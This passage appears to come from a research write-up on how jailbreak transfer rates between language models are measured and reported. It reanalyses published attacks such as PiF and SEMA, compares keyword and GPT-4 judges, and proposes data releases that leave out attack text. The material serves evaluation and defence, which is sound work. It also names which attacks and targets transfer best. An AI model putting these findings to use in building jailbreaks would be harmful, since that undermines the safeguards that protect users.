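| Average conditional rate, possible range | 0–51% | 43–58% |
| The same, if success on the source never makes success on a target less likely | 18–51% | 50–58% |

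The ranges in the third row overlap, so the totals alone don't prove that the conditional rate rose. Under the assumption in the last row, the rate could have stayed level only if the old attack's successes on every target overlapped almost as much as possible with its successes on the source. An increase is therefore likely, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points.

The tables have no row for plain requests. Subtracting the same baseline from both attacks' rates leaves the gap between them at 31.9 points but changes their ratio. If the targets answered an average of 10% of plain requests, uplift would rise from 8.4 points with the old attack to 40.3 with the new one, almost fivefold, while the raw rate rose less than threefold. The old attack may not have helped at all on some targets. It scored 17.8% on Vicuna 7B, which answered 24.3% of plain requests in HarmBench's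 own test, though that test covered 400 behaviors and this one covers 200.

The choice of target models affects the transfer rate more than any of this. With the new objective, the average rate is 77% for Qwen2, Yi, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but 15% for Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4. Yang and colleagues report this split and note that transfer to models with strong defenses remains difficult.

Published averages may also need recalculating, because some include the source model. In two further tests on other sets of requests, three of the four published averages do. On one set, the published average rises from 10.8% to 49.8%, but the average over the targets alone rises from 8.1% to 46.1%. On the other, the published average for the old attack is 32.3%, while the seven targets average 38.3%.

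Raw rates can measure whether the new objective produces prompts that break more models, and they show a clear gain. The joint results are needed to tell whether a prompt that works on Llama 3 is now more likely to work on other models.

### A source model that can't refuse

Lin and colleagues report that their attack, PiF, succeeded on 97.7% of 520 requests to GPT-4. They made the prompts using BERT-Large, a model that predicts missing words and can neither comply with a request nor refuse it. A conditional or joint rate would therefore be meaningless, so only the raw rate can be used.

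The choice of judge affects the rate most. The headline 97.7% comes from a keyword rule. When GPT-4 also had to confirm that the response was harmful, the rate was 63.6%. The search for prompts behind the 63.6% used this stricter test too, so applying it only afterwards, to the responses behind the 97.7%, would probably give an even lower rate.

The stricter test also narrows PiF's lead over other attacks. Its lead over ReNeLLM, for example, falls from 26.1 points to 4.7. The figures for the other attacks come from their own papers, which may have used different settings. PiF's average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.53 on GPT-4 and 4.63 on Vicuna 13B, although its success rates on the two models were within about two points of each other. The success rate therefore did not reflect a large difference in how harmful the outputs were.

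PiF also made more than one attempt per request, averaging 2.9 queries when BERT-Large was the source. The main comparison has no row for plain requests, which would need to be scored with the same keyword rule and given a similar number of attempts. Under the keyword rule of Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna 7B had a single-attempt baseline of 30%, so PiF's 99.8% on Vicuna 13B could include substantial baseline compliance.

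Lin and colleagues report the stricter results alongside the headline result, and they scored the three attacks in their main table by the same rule. Their 97.7% is good evidence that GPT-4 rarely gave a standard refusal, but 63.6% is the better figure for harmful compliance.

### A conditional rate with its totals

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models over several turns of conversation. Their transfer rate is the success rate on the target "using adversarial prompts that succeed against a source victim", so it is conditional on success against the source. They also publish the success rate on each model, so readers can calculate the other figures if the same prompts produced both the transfer and success tables. The table below shows this calculation for 159 HarmBench behaviors, with Qwen 2.5 3B as the source and GPT-4.1-mini as the target.

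| Attack | Success on source | Conditional rate (published) | Joint rate | Raw rate on target | Success on target among prompts that failed on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 74.5% | 88.6% | 66.0% | 79.8% | 54% |
| Crescendo | 40.9% | 76.9% | 31.4% | 47.8% | 28% |
| ActorAttack | 7.7% | 75.0% | 5.8% | 11.5% | 6% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 17.6% | 64.3% | 11.3% | 62.3% | 62% |
| FlipAttack | 0.0% | Undefined | 0.0% | 44.7% | 45% |

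Crescendo and ActorAttack have almost the same conditional rate, but Crescendo's joint rate is five times as high. ActorAttack's 75.0% comes from only about 12 prompts. Jigsaw Puzzle has a lower conditional rate than Crescendo but a higher raw rate. Its prompts worked on GPT-4.1-mini about equally often whether or not they had worked on Qwen, so an attacker would learn almost nothing by testing them on Qwen first.

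The published transfer table gives a dash instead of a rate for FlipAttack, although the attack succeeded against the target on 44.7% of behaviors. On another set of 520 requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source, its transfer rate of 33.3% comes from only 2 of 6 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 70%.

SEMA has the highest transfer rate on all three measures, but the figure depends on the measure used, with a conditional rate of 88.6%, a raw rate of 79.8% and a joint rate of 66.0%. Readers can't calculate uplift because there is no row for plain requests. If GPT-4.1-mini answered 10% of the plain requests, the uplift in the raw rate would be about 70 points.

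Readers should also check which models and requests were used to develop the attack. SEMA was trained against Llama 3.1 8B, so its published transfer from Qwen to Llama is to a model already used in its training. Its training also used 80% of the 520 requests in the other set, so the HarmBench results are better evidence about new requests. Feng and colleagues point out that the rival methods Crescendo and ActorAttack also had an advantage, because their conversations were developed with GPT-4.1-mini, the target in the table.

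### The smallest useful data release

Reanalysis often fails for lack of detail. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their own case study because the logged data weren't enough, and they warn that later corrections are often impossible without very detailed logs. For transfer rates, the log can still be small. It needs one row per attack prompt, with five entries:

- an identifier for the behavior
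- an identifier for the attack prompt
- whether the target complied with the plain request
- whether the attack prompt succeeded on the source
- whether the attack prompt succeeded on the target

The invented log would have 400 rows. Anyone could calculate from them every figure in the earlier sections that needs one response per prompt, and confidence intervals that account for prompts sharing a behavior. Researchers who can't release the rows can still publish eight counts.

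| Plain request to the target | Attack prompt on the source | Succeeds on the target | Fails on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | Succeeds | 54 | 6 |
| Answered | Fails | 16 | 4 |
| Refused | Succeeds | 42 | 98 |
| Refused | Fails | 18 | 162 |

These counts are enough to compute the raw, joint and conditional rates. Because every behavior has four prompts, they are also enough to compute uplift and the refused-only rate. Computing the any-prompt rate or a sound confidence interval requires the behavior identifiers, which the counts don't include.

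If testers draw several responses per prompt, they should report each prompt's outcome as the number of successes and the number of attempts. A yes-or-no label hides how close a prompt came to the threshold. Chang and colleagues found that, of the prompts a model did not refuse in at least 90% of attempts, only 75.0% met the same threshold on a near-copy of that model. Yet the two models' rates over all prompts had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. With the counts, readers can apply a different threshold or none.

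Two more columns are easy to add. One records the source model's answer to the plain request, which shows whether a success on that model needed an attack. The other identifies each prompt's template, so readers can account for prompts that share one. A short note should give the model versions, judge, system prompt and sampling settings.

### Publishing outcomes without the attack text

None of these calculations requires the wording of an attack. Chang and colleagues released the judge's labels for every prompt. They gave each prompt's identifier and source instead of its text, and left out the models' responses. All the prompts came from published collections, so other researchers can look them up and repeat the test.

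The same approach carries more risk when the target is a widely used product. If the identifiers point to public prompts, the file also shows which prompts work. Researchers can replace the prompt identifiers with random ones and keep the public identifiers for behaviors. Outsiders could then recalculate every rate without being able to look up the successful attacks.

If researchers withhold the text of prompts and responses, readers can't check whether an attack prompt is still a request for the original behavior or whether the judge labeled the response correctly. Publishing human labels for a sample of responses can reduce this problem. Researchers can also give the full prompts and responses to the target's developer or to an independent evaluator, who can check the labels and repeat the test on later versions of the model.
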